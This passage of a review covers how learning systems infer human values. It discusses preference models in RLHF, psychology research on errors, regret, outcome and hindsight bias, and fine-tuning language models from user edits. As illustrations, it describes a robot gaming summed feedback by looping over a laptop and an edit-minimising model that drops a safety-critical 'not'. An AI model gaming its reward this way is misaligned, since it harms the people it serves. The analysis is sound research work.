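where $V$ is the person's own estimate of how well things will go afterwards. The learner estimates $r$ and $V$ separately. In the example, the person's mistaken hope about the left side becomes part of $V$, and $r$ still shows that they want the treasure.

They prove that this can recover a reward function that matches the person's goals even when their beliefs are wrong. The proof assumes that people expect what happens in a clip to affect the future only temporarily. That assumption may be reasonable when a robot takes a wrong turn, but it is doubtful when a robot destroys a laptop, and people may care most about avoiding harms that can't be undone.

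People's judgments also depend on what they believe about the agent's abilities. If a robot carries a cup through a narrow gap between the laptop and the edge of the table, someone who thinks its arm is steady may see a sensible shortcut, while someone who thinks it is clumsy may see a mistake. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) proposes a model that includes such beliefs, and reports a study in which changing what people believed about an agent's abilities changed their preferences. An owner who loses confidence in a robot might therefore start rejecting routes they used to accept, even though they don't care any more about the laptop.

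A learner can make a similar error about the agent. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual calculation assumes the agent will act perfectly after each action. If a steady robot gets through the gap and a clumsy one spills the coffee, a learner that assumes both were acting perfectly will attribute the difference to chance. The paper's method records which policy produced each clip and calculates technical regret from what that policy would go on to achieve.

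### Changing how people judge

Designers can also change how people make comparisons. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to push people towards one preference model or the other, mostly using the delivery van game.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards total reward | Shift towards technical regret |
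|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them, then tested them in a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, but small | Not significant |

Displaying the numbers isn't practical outside an experiment, because it requires knowing the reward function in advance. Training is more practical, but calculating technical regret is hard. In the other game, people who had learned to calculate it reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards. There was also less room for improvement, because people without this training already answered more as if they were judging mistakes.

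In the last experiment, compared with the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards total reward, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. The researchers then added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. They asked one group which path they would prefer to start with, hoping to focus attention on where the van ended up, but this significantly shifted answers towards technical regret instead. Each group had only ten people, so the finding needs repeating, but it suggests that designers should test a question's wording rather than assume it works as intended.

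Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that designers could collect both kinds of judgement. Comparisons of outcomes can show that people prefer winning a lottery to losing it, even if comparisons of decisions show that they consider buying a ticket a mistake. Judgements of decisions could also help measure how bad people consider an outcome. If an owner calls a risky shortcut a mistake even when nothing spills, the owner has in effect turned down a gamble.

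Ordinary comparisons therefore contain judgements about mistakes, even when designers interpret them as judgements about outcomes. But none of these experiments measured felt regret. The researchers calculated technical regret from points that they themselves had assigned, and participants judged a van's choices rather than their own past choices.

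## Psychology experiments on errors and regret

Psychologists have spent decades studying how people react to their own mistakes, whereas the delivery van experiments asked people to judge somebody else's driving. Most of this psychological research was done without machines in mind. Some of it examines what people learn from an error and what they convey by making one. This matters to a value learner because an owner who has misunderstood a failure can't explain it correctly. Other experiments examine what makes people feel regret and whether that regret reflects what they care about.

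### Confident mistakes

The surer people are of a wrong answer, the better they remember the correction, which psychologists call the *hypercorrection effect*. For example, someone who is sure that Minnesota is the largest US state east of the Mississippi, and then reads that the answer is Georgia, tends to remember the correction better than someone who only guessed Minnesota.

Metcalfe and Eich (2019), in *Memory and truth*, asked whether this happens with any surprising feedback or only when the person was actually wrong. In five experiments, 147 Columbia students answered general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then saw a word in red for two seconds, with instructions to learn it. The word was either the right answer or a plausible wrong one. A first test asked for the red word, and a later one asked for the true answer.

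Metcalfe and Eich measured the effect with a statistic called gamma. It uses every pair of questions that differ both in the person's confidence and in whether they later recalled the red word. Gamma is the share of these pairs in which the person recalled the word for the more confident answer, minus the share in which they recalled the word for the less confident one. A gamma of 0.3 means a 65% to 35% split, and 0 means confidence made no difference.

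| First answer | Red word | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 | Exp. 4 | Exp. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | True | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Wrong | False | – | – | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Right | False | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.17 | −0.01 |

Students who had been right didn't hypercorrect towards a false answer, however confident they were. The gap between the first and last rows was too noisy to be statistically significant in the first and third experiments, but clear in the second and fourth. Metcalfe and Eich suggest that people quickly check the feedback against what else they know. Someone who answered "Georgia" and then reads "Texas" can recall that Texas is on the wrong side of the river.

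The middle row is more worrying because students who had been confidently wrong absorbed false feedback in the same way as true feedback. For example, someone who thinks Minnesota is east of the Mississippi may not know enough geography to reject Texas as false feedback.

The basic effect is well established, and *"A" for Effort* found it again with different participants. It isn't universal, though. *Two Failures to Replicate the Derring Effect*, a paper on whether deliberate errors help memory, mentions the effect but cites a dissent by Griffiths and Higham (2018), whose *Beyond Hypercorrection* found that people corrected their answers to trick questions equally well whether or not they had been confident in them. The effect can also be short-lived. In the first and third experiments by Metcalfe and Eich, where students could not tell which red words to trust, it had faded by the final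 test.

These experiments used trivia questions, which have answers that can be checked, so they bear most directly on an owner's factual beliefs, such as how steady the robot's arm is. An owner who was sure the arm was steady and then sees it spill coffee will probably remember that it isn't. If the owner later refuses to let the arm near the laptop, the refusal may reflect only this new belief.

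The false feedback also matters. Suppose the arm slipped, but the robot reports that the table wobbled. An owner who had confidently misjudged the arm may struggle to reject this report. If they accept it, their explanation of the failure would repeat the robot's error, and the robot would mistake it for independent evidence.

People seem to learn more from a correction when they made the error themselves. In *Can we learn from errors?*, Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2022) had 120 students memorise sentences such as "The baby stayed awake all night", which people often misremember as "The baby cried all night". Seeing the correct sentence helped students more after they had tried to recall it than after they had reread a version that was sometimes wrong. A robot's owner who has predicted what it will do may therefore learn more from seeing it fail than an owner who only reads a report of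 the failure.

### What a failed attempt shows an observer

Toddlers seem to understand failed attempts without the explicit rules that learning algorithms need. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do something with a toy. In one case the adult tried to pull a dumbbell apart, but a hand slipped off the end each time.

The experiment used five toys that the children could not have seen before, and split 40 children into four groups of ten. One group saw the adult succeed, and another saw the adult only fail. A third saw the adult handle the toys without trying to do anything in particular, and the last saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

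| What the children saw | Trials in which they did what the adult intended |
|---|---|
| The adult succeeding | 38 of 50 |
| The adult failing | 40 of 50 |
| The adult handling the toy | 10 of 50 |
| Nothing | 12 of 50 |

Children who watched failed attempts completed the intended act as often as children who watched successful ones. In a second experiment with 60 children, a mechanical device with pincers made the same slipping movements on the dumbbell as a person did. Only 10% of the children who watched the device pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 60% of those who watched the person. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age already understand people, but not things, in terms of goals.

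Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, offered a more modest explanation, that a child who sees beads dangled over the rim of a cup may simply notice that the beads would fit in the cup. To test this, they added a group that saw each toy before and after the action, while a screen hid what the adult did.

Huang and colleagues' 40 toddlers did the intended action in 76% of trials after seeing it succeed, 54% after seeing failed attempts, 48% when the action was hidden from them, and 25% after seeing the toys merely handled. The first three figures didn't differ significantly. Counting only the first thing each child did, the rate was 60% after a success and 32% after a failure, which was no better than when the action was hidden. In a second experiment, putting the relevant parts of the toys next to each other worked about as well as showing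 a failed attempt.

This weakens the claim that the toddlers were inferring intentions, but doesn't refute it. The group with the screen had seen the finished result, which the failed-attempt group never did, so similar scores could have different causes. With ten children per group, the experiment could also have missed real differences. The result with the mechanical pincers also remains hard to explain if the children were only learning about the toys.

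Both accounts imply that the children brought a lot of knowledge to the task, either about what people try to do or about what objects are for. For a learning algorithm, this matters more than which account is right. The adult's failures were also unusually helpful, because the stick missed its button to the left, then to the right, then above, so the misses surrounded the target. The experiments concerned something the adult wanted to achieve. Inferring what someone was trying to avoid may be harder, because no object suggests it.

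### Learning less from one's own failures

Adults may be worse at using their own failures than other people's. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019), in *Not Learning From Failure*, report five studies with 1,674 people. In their main task, participants guess which of two unfamiliar symbols stands for an animal. They are told that they are right or wrong, and are later asked which of the same two symbols stands for a non-living thing. Because there are only two options, participants can work out the answer from either kind of feedback.

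People still did better on the later test if they had been told they were right. Those told they were wrong also remembered fewer of their guesses. Participants learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes, so Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that failure threatens the ego and makes people stop paying attention.

In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) repeated the task with 520 people and looked for conditions that would remove the effect. In one experiment, some participants earned 50 cents for each correct test answer, while others began with the full amount and lost 50 cents for each wrong one, so the same score led to the same payment. In the other, some participants saw the correct answer after each guess.

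| Condition | Test score after failure | Test score after success |
|---|---|---|
| Earn money for right answers | 52% | 88% |
| Lose money for wrong answers | 70% | 79% |
| Correct answer not shown | 62% | 86% |
| Correct answer shown | 75% | 85% |

The effect appeared in the first and third rows, which copied the original design. In the other two rows the gap was no longer statistically significant, but people still didn't learn more from failure than from success. The evidence that showing the correct answer narrows the gap is the weaker of the two, because the narrowing was statistically significant only after Keith and colleagues adjusted for differences in personality. *Learning from failure* (2024) reports a similar pattern in six experiments with 1,306 people. The effect replicated, but it disappeared when the researchers added a short lesson after the feedback, and in some conditions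 people then learned more from failure.

*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* argues that the test is flawed, in which case replications don't help. People who learned nothing may still answer consistently with their first guess. For example, someone who guessed that the left symbol meant "animal" and ignored the feedback will later say that the right one means "non-living thing". The scoring counts this as correct if the first guess was right and incorrect if it was wrong.

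A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 40% of people learn the answer from either kind of feedback. The rest ignore the feedback, and 80% of them stick to their first guess. After success, the average score is 40% plus 80% of the remaining 60%, or 88%. After failure, it is 40% plus 20% of the remaining 60%, or 52%. These match the scores in the first row of the table, even though both groups in the calculation learned equally well.

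The commentary also reports an experiment that reproduced the effect without giving any feedback. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach answered in *Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently"* that consistency explains the results of some tasks but not theirs, because it could do so only if people preferred their first hunch to new information. However, Fishbach's later review, *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (2026), lists sticking with one's first intuition as one of two obstacles in this same task. The size of the original effect is therefore doubtful. The finding that people forget their own failed guesses is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on how the later test is scored.

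Fishbach's review also reports that, despite this effect, people learn more from trying and failing than from reading questions and answers together. Another problem, according to the review, is that people undervalue information about what to avoid. In one game, three boxes hold a gain of 80 cents, a gain of 20 cents and a loss of 20 cents. Before choosing a box, players can learn either where the small gain is or where the loss is. Players who learn where the loss is can choose between the two gains, which average 50 cents. Players who learn where the small gain is can take it or pick one of the other two boxes, which average 30 cents. About a third of players still preferred to learn where the small gain was.

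People also keep their failures to themselves. Fishbach cites research in which teachers shared successes but not failures, even anonymously. A system that relies on its owner to volunteer what went wrong may therefore learn least about mistakes the owner contributed to, such as approving a bad route. The results on other people's failures suggest asking about a robot's or a neighbour's mistakes, which the owner may describe more clearly than their own.

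### Punishment as a message

When a robot makes a mistake, its owner can scold it. Many learning algorithms treat a scolding as a negative reward to be minimized. This is reasonable only if people reward and punish in the way the algorithm assumes.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, compared two accounts of how people use rewards and punishments to teach. People may intend them as reinforcement for the learner to maximise, or as communication, with each one signalling whether the last action was right. In the task, people trained a virtual dog to take a path to its destination without trampling a garden, praising or punishing its steps.

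The two accounts predict different behaviour when the dog goes wrong and then recovers. A teacher who treats feedback as a reward must ensure that the dog never gains by leaving the path. A teacher who uses feedback to communicate praises the recovery because it was a step in the right direction. Across three sets of experiments, people strongly favoured communication. Their feedback often gave a positive total for a loop of actions, which a learner could repeat forever to collect more reward.

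The same thing could happen with the coffee robot. Suppose its owner's feedback looks like this:

| What the robot does | Feedback |
|---|---|
| Moves along the table towards the armchair | +1 |
| Swings over the laptop | −1 |
| Swings back to where it started | +1 |

One circuit earns 1 point. If a successful delivery earns 10, a robot that adds up its feedback scores higher by circling a hundred times, passing over the laptop each time. Despite punishing every pass, the owner has taught the robot to make more of them. A robot that treated each number as a judgment of a single step would keep to the table and deliver the coffee.

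This resembles the confusion between technical regret and reward that Knox and colleagues describe, in which small errors could also make circling attractive. Here the owner's feedback contains no errors, but the robot treats it as the wrong kind of signal.

Adding up punishments also gives a poor estimate of how bad someone thinks something is. An owner might say "no" 20 times about a tilted cup, because the robot is slow to learn, and shout once about the laptop, which the robot then avoids. If each "no" counts as 1 and the shout as 5, tilting the cup comes out four times as bad as endangering the laptop, because the total mainly reflects how long the robot took to learn.

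People's judgement of even a single action depends on what came before it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog whose behaviour improved, stayed the same or got worse before reaching the same final behaviour in each case. They responded more favourably to that behaviour when the dog had been improving. This fits the evidence that people punish a robot for falling short of what they expected. But the teams behind the two findings overlap, and both used simple virtual animals. Someone training a real dog, which does respond to treats as rewards, might behave differently.

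A learner could still use punishments as evidence of what its owner considers bad. It would have to model the owner as a teacher choosing a signal, and infer what the owner thought the robot still needed to know. A sudden shout at a robot that has otherwise behaved well would then be stronger evidence than the twentieth "no".

### Regretting actions and regretting inaction

Regret varies with things that have little to do with how much someone cares, although it seems to be more direct evidence of their values because they are judging their own choice. Armstrong's proposal to treat expressions of regret as true depends on this directness.

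How much regret people expect someone to feel depends partly on whether that person acted. Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *The Psychology of Preferences*, described two investors who would each have been \$1,200 richer with different shares. One had switched out of the better company, and the other had considered switching into it but decided against it. Asked who would be more upset, 92% of respondents chose the one who had switched.

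Gilovich and Medvec (1994) found that time can reverse this pattern. In *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, they asked people to recall their most regrettable action and inaction, and to say which they regretted more. When considering the past week, 53% chose the action, but 84% chose the inaction when considering their whole lives. Participants also read about two unhappy students, one who moved to another college and one who stayed, neither of whom became happier. Most participants (76%) expected the one who moved to feel more regret at first, but 63% expected the one who stayed to feel more in the long run.

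Gilovich and Medvec suggest several reasons why people come to regret inaction more than action over time. People take steps to repair a bad action, or find some good in it. The fears that once justified doing nothing come to seem trivial. And people can always imagine a better result from something they never tried.

Kahneman objected that regret over action and regret over inaction may not be the same feeling. Regret about an action is hot and immediate, while much of the regret people report over things they didn't do is wistful and not very painful. The three psychologists set out their differences together in *Varieties of Regret* (1998) and largely agreed that regrets over inaction include both wistfulness and something closer to despair. The long-term pattern seems fairly general. In *Regrets of Action and Inaction Across Cultures* (2003), Gilovich, Wang and colleagues also found it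 in China, Japan and Russia.

Which choice people treat as the default also depends on the situation. *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002) described football coaches whose teams lost a match. If the team had also lost its previous match, people expected a coach who kept the same players to feel more regret than one who changed them. The earlier defeat had given the coach a reason to make changes, so keeping the same players now needed a justification.

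A system that surveys its owner will therefore get different answers depending on when it asks. On the evening after the spill, the owner may most regret sending the robot over the laptop, but years later they may most regret never letting it help with the garden. This difference doesn't imply that their values changed. Asking early is probably better for learning what people consider bad, because lifelong regrets are mostly about good things people missed and under-represent harms they caused or suffered through their own actions.

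### Forecasts of regret

People mispredict their regret, which is a problem for designers who would prefer to ask before anything goes wrong, with a question such as "How much would you regret it if the robot ruined your laptop?"

Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004), in *Looking Forward to Looking Backward*, tested this on a subway platform. Some riders who had missed a train, either narrowly or by several minutes, reported how they felt, while others imagined being in the same position. The riders who imagined it expected to feel much more regret after a near miss than after a clear miss, but the difference was much smaller among those who had actually missed a train. The riders who imagined it made the same error about self-blame. An earlier study in the paper found a similar gap between expected and actual regret when students narrowly lost a contest.

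The researchers explain this by suggesting that people are better at excusing themselves than they realise. A rider who imagines missing the train by a minute thinks, "I should have got up earlier," but one who has actually missed it blames the ticket barrier. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that people who pay to avoid future regret may be buying emotional insurance they don't need.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) questioned the wider claim that people overestimate how strongly they will react to events. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, they argued that many studies had asked forecasters how they would feel about a particular event, but had asked people who experienced it how they felt in general, which would make the forecasts look exaggerated. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013) that the bias also appears in studies without this flaw. The objection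 applies less to the subway result, which concerns the difference between a near miss and a clear one. But that result rests on a small set of studies about minor disappointments, so it provides little evidence about regret over a serious harm.

A learner shouldn't simply trust the regret people feel over the regret they predict, because people may feel less regret once they have found an excuse, even if they cared just as much about the outcome. An owner who decides that the laptop was due for replacement anyway may still take great care of the next one. Since forecasts can exaggerate how bad an outcome is and felt regret can understate it, neither is a reliable measure of strength. The owner's willingness to pay for a detour next time avoids part of the problem, though an owner who dreads regret too much may overpay.

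### Sound decisions and bad luck

Regret also depends on how things turned out, even when nobody could have predicted it. In one case from *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), a 55-year-old man with a heart condition can have an operation that would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients die from it. Participants rated the doctor's decision to operate more highly if they read that the man had survived than if they read that he had died.

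*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result when the result reveals nothing the decision-maker could have known. Baron and Hershey found it in five studies of medical choices and gambles for money. Participants understood that they had all the information the decision-maker had. Those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings, but the outcomes still affected them. With the gambles, people also judged a choice more favorably when the rejected option would have turned out badly.

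In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first of the five studies with 692 people and again found the bias. Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable, however. If a surgeon's patients keep dying, the deaths are evidence about the surgeon's skill. Likewise, an owner who has seen one spill may have good reason to think that the arm is less steady than the manual claims. Baron and Hershey ruled out this explanation by stating the risks, but in a real kitchen the owner's change of mind will be a mix of bias and learning.

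In *hindsight bias*, a related error, people who know what happened overestimate how likely it was beforehand. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, with four possible endings. Those who were told how it ended considered that ending more probable, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know. A meta-analysis of 95 studies by Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) found a modest average effect. The bias can also follow a confident error. Metcalfe and Eich cite work in which people who had just learned the right answer often said they had known it all along.

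Hindsight bias can badly distort an estimate of how much someone minds a bad outcome. Suppose going around the laptop loses 1 point for distance, and going over it carries a 1% chance of a spill. After a spill, the owner says that going over was a mistake. If the owner is judging by the true risk, a spill must be worse for them than losing 100 points. But if hindsight makes them think the chance was 30%, the same remark implies only that a spill is worse than losing about 3 points. A learner that assumes the owner remembers the risk correctly will set its lower bound on the harm of a spill about 30 times too high.

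### A good bet that loses

Suppose someone accepts a bet with an 80% chance of winning \$100 and a 20% chance of losing \$100. Let each dollar won count as 1 point and each dollar lost subtract $k$ points, so that $k$ measures how much they mind losing. On average, the bet is worth

$$0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 100k = 80 - 20k$$

This is positive whenever $k$ is less than 4. For someone with $k = 2$, the bet is worth 40 points, so accepting it is clearly right. They lose and say, "I wish I hadn't taken that bet." The next day they get the same offer and accept again.

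| How the learner interprets the evidence | Inequality | What it infers |
|---|---|---|
| The regret means that losing was worse than not betting | $0 > -100k$ | $k$ is above 0 |
| The regret means that betting was a mistake | $0 > 80 - 20k$ | $k$ is above 4 |
| The person accepts the same bet again | $80 - 20k > 0$ | $k$ is below 4 |

The first interpretation is true but nearly useless, because almost everyone would rather not lose \$100. The second is false and would lead the learner to turn down bets this person wants. The person's next choice is more informative than their regret, because it puts an upper limit on how much they mind losing.

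More regrets would mislead the learner further. Over 100 such bets, the person will lose about 20 times and may regret each loss, but will finish about \$6,000 ahead. A system trying to minimise these regrets would refuse every bet. A cautious robot could fail its owner in the same way, by never taking a small risk that the owner would knowingly accept.

### When regret is informative

Regret can reveal what someone values only if they know what the alternative would have brought. In *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (Camille, Coricelli and colleagues, 2004), participants chose between two wheels of fortune and rated their feelings after the spin. When they could also see the other wheel's result, the same winnings felt worse if the other wheel would have paid more. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, didn't show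 this reaction.

An owner rarely finds out what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. They know that the cup spilled on the laptop, but not whether the robot would have tripped on the rug if it had gone around. So when they regret the robot's choice, they are comparing a real accident with an imagined success. A robot could help by showing them a simulation of the other route, including its risks. The simulation would have to be accurate, since people who have just been confidently wrong seem to be poor at rejecting false information.

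The person also has to judge the choice separately from how it happened to turn out. Asking "Knowing only what you knew then, would you do the same again?" may help, but Baron and Hershey's participants let outcomes sway them even though they thought this was wrong, and the delivery van study found that asking about "better decision-making" didn't significantly change people's answers. Collecting the judgement before the outcome is known should work better, as should offering the choice again, as long as the person hasn't learned anything new about the risks in the meantime.

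The learner needs less of this care when someone regrets a decision that turned out well. Suppose the cup passes over the laptop, nothing spills, and the owner still says, "I shouldn't have let it do that." Outcome bias and hindsight bias would both have made the decision look better, so they can't explain the remark. If the owner also knew the true risk, the learner can treat the remark as if the owner had refused the gamble, which sets a lower bound on how bad a spill is for them.

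## Edits and complaints in the records of language models

People who ask a chatbot to draft an email often change the draft before sending it. They do this for their own sake, without being asked for feedback, and the service can store both versions. An edit replaces what the system did with something the person preferred, as a push on a robot's arm does, but edits are much easier to collect.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a learner can interpret a draft and the user's edited version in three ways. It can treat the edited version as a target to imitate, as a text the user prefers to the draft, or it can take the amount of editing as a sign of how bad the draft was.

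### Three ways to learn from an edit

The user's request is $x$, the model's draft is $y$ and the edited version is $y'$. The model is a policy $\pi$ that writes $y$ in response to $x$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$.

To learn by *imitation*, the model trains to make the edited versions as probable as possible:

$$\max_\pi\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i)$$

This assumes that the edited text is close to what the user ideally wanted. If the user fixed the worst sentence and left the other bad ones alone, the model learns to write those too.

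To learn from a *preference*, the model trains to make the edited version more probable relative to the draft:

$$\max_\pi\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\, \text{logistic}\left(\kappa \log\frac{\pi(y'_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y'_i \mid x_i)} - \kappa \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}\right)$$

This is direct preference optimization. $\pi_0$ is the model before training, and $\kappa$ controls how closely the trained model stays to it. The method assumes only that the edit was an improvement, just as Losey and O'Malley assume that a push is an improvement.

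To learn from a *cost*, the learner counts the words the user inserted, deleted or replaced. It trains a function $f$ to predict this number from the request and the draft, then trains the model to write drafts with a low predicted cost:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[f(x, y) + \kappa \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Scoring a draft by how much people edit it assumes that larger edits mean a worse draft. The score ignores what people changed the text to, so correcting ten words and deleting ten words count the same.

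Misra and colleagues prove guarantees on how well each method can do with enough data. The guarantee for imitation depends on $\gamma$, the smallest chance that a user turns a draft into the best possible text. Even with unlimited data, it allows an error proportional to $1 - \gamma$ and to how far the original model was from the best one. The factor $1 - \gamma$ is 0.1 if $\gamma$ is 0.9, but if users make only small improvements and $\gamma$ is 0.1, it is 0.9 and imitation may barely improve the model.

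Preference learning has no such leftover error, but it needs drafts and edits varied enough to tell good models from bad ones. Learning from costs works best when the cost follows a simple rule and the original model already writes good drafts fairly often.

The proof for preferences also assumes that how much more often users change text A into text B than B into A depends on how much more probable B is than A under the best model. Misra and colleagues define the best model as the one whose drafts people change least, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. So they use the amount of editing as the standard even when the learner uses imitation or preferences.

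### Which method reduces editing most

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference learning on summaries and emails. They didn't run the cost method because it was hard to implement. A language model played the user, with a hidden list of preferences such as "brief" and "second person narrative". A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy the whole list, while a "weak" user edited it to satisfy a few items picked each time.

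They also tried two combinations. The first summed the imitation and preference objectives during training. The second trained the models separately, then usually used the one that had needed the least editing so far, but occasionally tried the others. The table shows the average number of word changes per word of draft over 200 test requests, always with a strong user.

| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
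|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation helped much more with summaries when the training edits came from the strong user, as the theory predicts. Preference learning worked best for emails but made one set of summaries worse than they were without training. Models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim their output.

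Neither combination was best in every column, but both avoided the worst results. They trailed the best method in any column by at most about 0.16, while imitation trailed by up to 0.58 and preference learning by up to 0.87. The pattern was similar when a different language model played the user during testing.

This supports using an edit in more than one way. But the simulated users had no stake in the text, and the score measured only how much they changed it. The experiment therefore shows which methods reduce editing. That is a reasonable goal for a writing assistant, but it differs from learning what people most want to avoid.

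### Why a small edit can fix a serious error

Suppose a chatbot drafts a 100-word note for a patient, including the sentence "It is safe to take these tablets with alcohol." A nurse inserts "not". Another 100-word draft is accurate but stiff, and the nurse changes 80 words to make it friendlier.

Correcting the dangerous error takes 0.01 changes per word of draft, and correcting the stiff tone takes 0.8. A model trained to minimise this measure would leave out "not" in 79 notes to avoid writing one stiff note.

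The other two methods avoid this absurd exchange rate but don't recover the right one. Preference learning turns each edit into one pair of texts, which shows only which version was better. In imitation, "not" is one of 101 words, and the model was already likely to write most of the others.

The effort of editing shows only the least that a fault could matter to the nurse, just as a short detour does for the coffee robot. If each change takes two seconds, the nurse spent two seconds fixing the dangerous sentence and 160 fixing the tone, so each fault mattered at least enough to justify that time. The nurse would surely have spent an hour on the missing "not" if necessary, but the edit doesn't show this because it took only two seconds.

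A draft that the nurse sends unchanged can set an upper bound on how much a flaw bothers them. If they read the stiff note and send it anyway, the stiffness bothers them less than 160 seconds of work would. The same reasoning gives a badly wrong answer for the note with the missing "not", because a nurse who sends it most likely didn't notice the error.

### Translators' and annotators' edits

Researchers had worked on each of these uses of edits before Misra and colleagues compared them. Translators routinely correct machine translations before publication. Developers then usually discard the machine's draft and train the next system to imitate the corrected version. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024), Berger, Exel and colleagues argue that this wastes useful evidence, because the translator has also shown what was wrong with the draft. People often find it hard to choose between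 two plausible translations, whereas a translator who edits a draft is deliberately improving it.

They trained a language model on about 7,000 edited translations from English into German and 9,300 into Russian. The first two columns of results show how often the model gave the translator's version a higher probability than the machine's draft, among test pairs in which the two differed. The last column shows an automatic quality score out of 100.

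| Training | Prefers the edited version (German) | Prefers the edited version (Russian) | Quality of Russian translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 59% | 65 |
| Imitation | 62% | 57% | 94 |
| Preference | 68% | 62% | 73 |
| Imitation, then preference | 70% | 63% | 94 |

Training the model to imitate the translators' versions made them more probable, but it also made the faulty drafts, which it never trained on, more probable because the two texts were so similar. Something similar would happen with the nurse's note, since the safe and dangerous sentences differ by one word.

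Preference learning separated the two versions better, but it can do this without making the model likely to produce either. The untrained model was bad at translating into Russian and often translated its instructions instead of the text, so it needed imitation to learn the task. Imitation followed by preference learning gave better quality scores than imitation alone in both languages, though the gain in Russian was less than one point.

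Translators left 57% of the Russian drafts unchanged, compared with 6% of the German ones. Imitation learning can use an unchanged draft as an example of acceptable work, but preference learning can't use it because there is no second text to compare it with.

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, measured success by how much editing users had to do. Their system, CIPHER, uses a language model to infer what preference would explain an edit, and stores it in words, such as "bullet-point formatting". When a new request arrives, CIPHER looks up the preferences it inferred for similar documents and adds them to the model's instructions, without changing the model itself.

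With GPT-4 playing the user, CIPHER reduced editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. Because the preferences depended on the kind of document, two systems that inferred a single preference for everything led to 20% and 35% more editing on summaries than no learning did. In a small check, seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries and preferred CIPHER's to the best competing method's in 73% of cases.

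Written preferences have the advantage that users can read and correct them. For example, CIPHER inferred that the simulated user wanted summaries of research papers in bullet points with emojis, but the hidden list of preferences mentioned emojis and not bullet points. A real user could delete "bullet points" from the inferred preference.

But CIPHER looks for a new explanation only when the edit is larger than a threshold that the designer sets. It treats smaller edits as confirmation that its existing description of the user was right. If the threshold is more than one word, CIPHER would treat the nurse's "not" this way.

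Developers can also pay people to edit. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained its language models, describes annotators who chose the better of two responses and could then improve it by editing it or telling the model what to change. For some requests, this produced three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Meta used these rankings to train its reward model.

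The annotators also rated how much better the chosen response was, on a four-point scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta used these ratings to discard pairs that were too similar. For Llama 2, it had also used them to train the reward model to leave a wider gap in scores when the preference was stronger. It dropped this for Llama 3 because it helped less as the amount of data grew, so that reward model trained only on the order of the responses.

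Other developers keep the explanation together with the edit. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, collected written feedback and edits from human annotators and used them to train one model to criticise a draft response and another to revise it using the criticism. A third model writes the draft. Producing more drafts, criticisms and revisions improved results on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The training teaches a system how to act on an objection, but the annotators were improving text for somebody else and, unlike a user who edits an email, did not have to live with the result.

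### Complaints in the next message

Many users tell the chatbot what was wrong with a bad response and let it try again, rather than editing the response themselves. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants the answer "YES" or "NO". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only."

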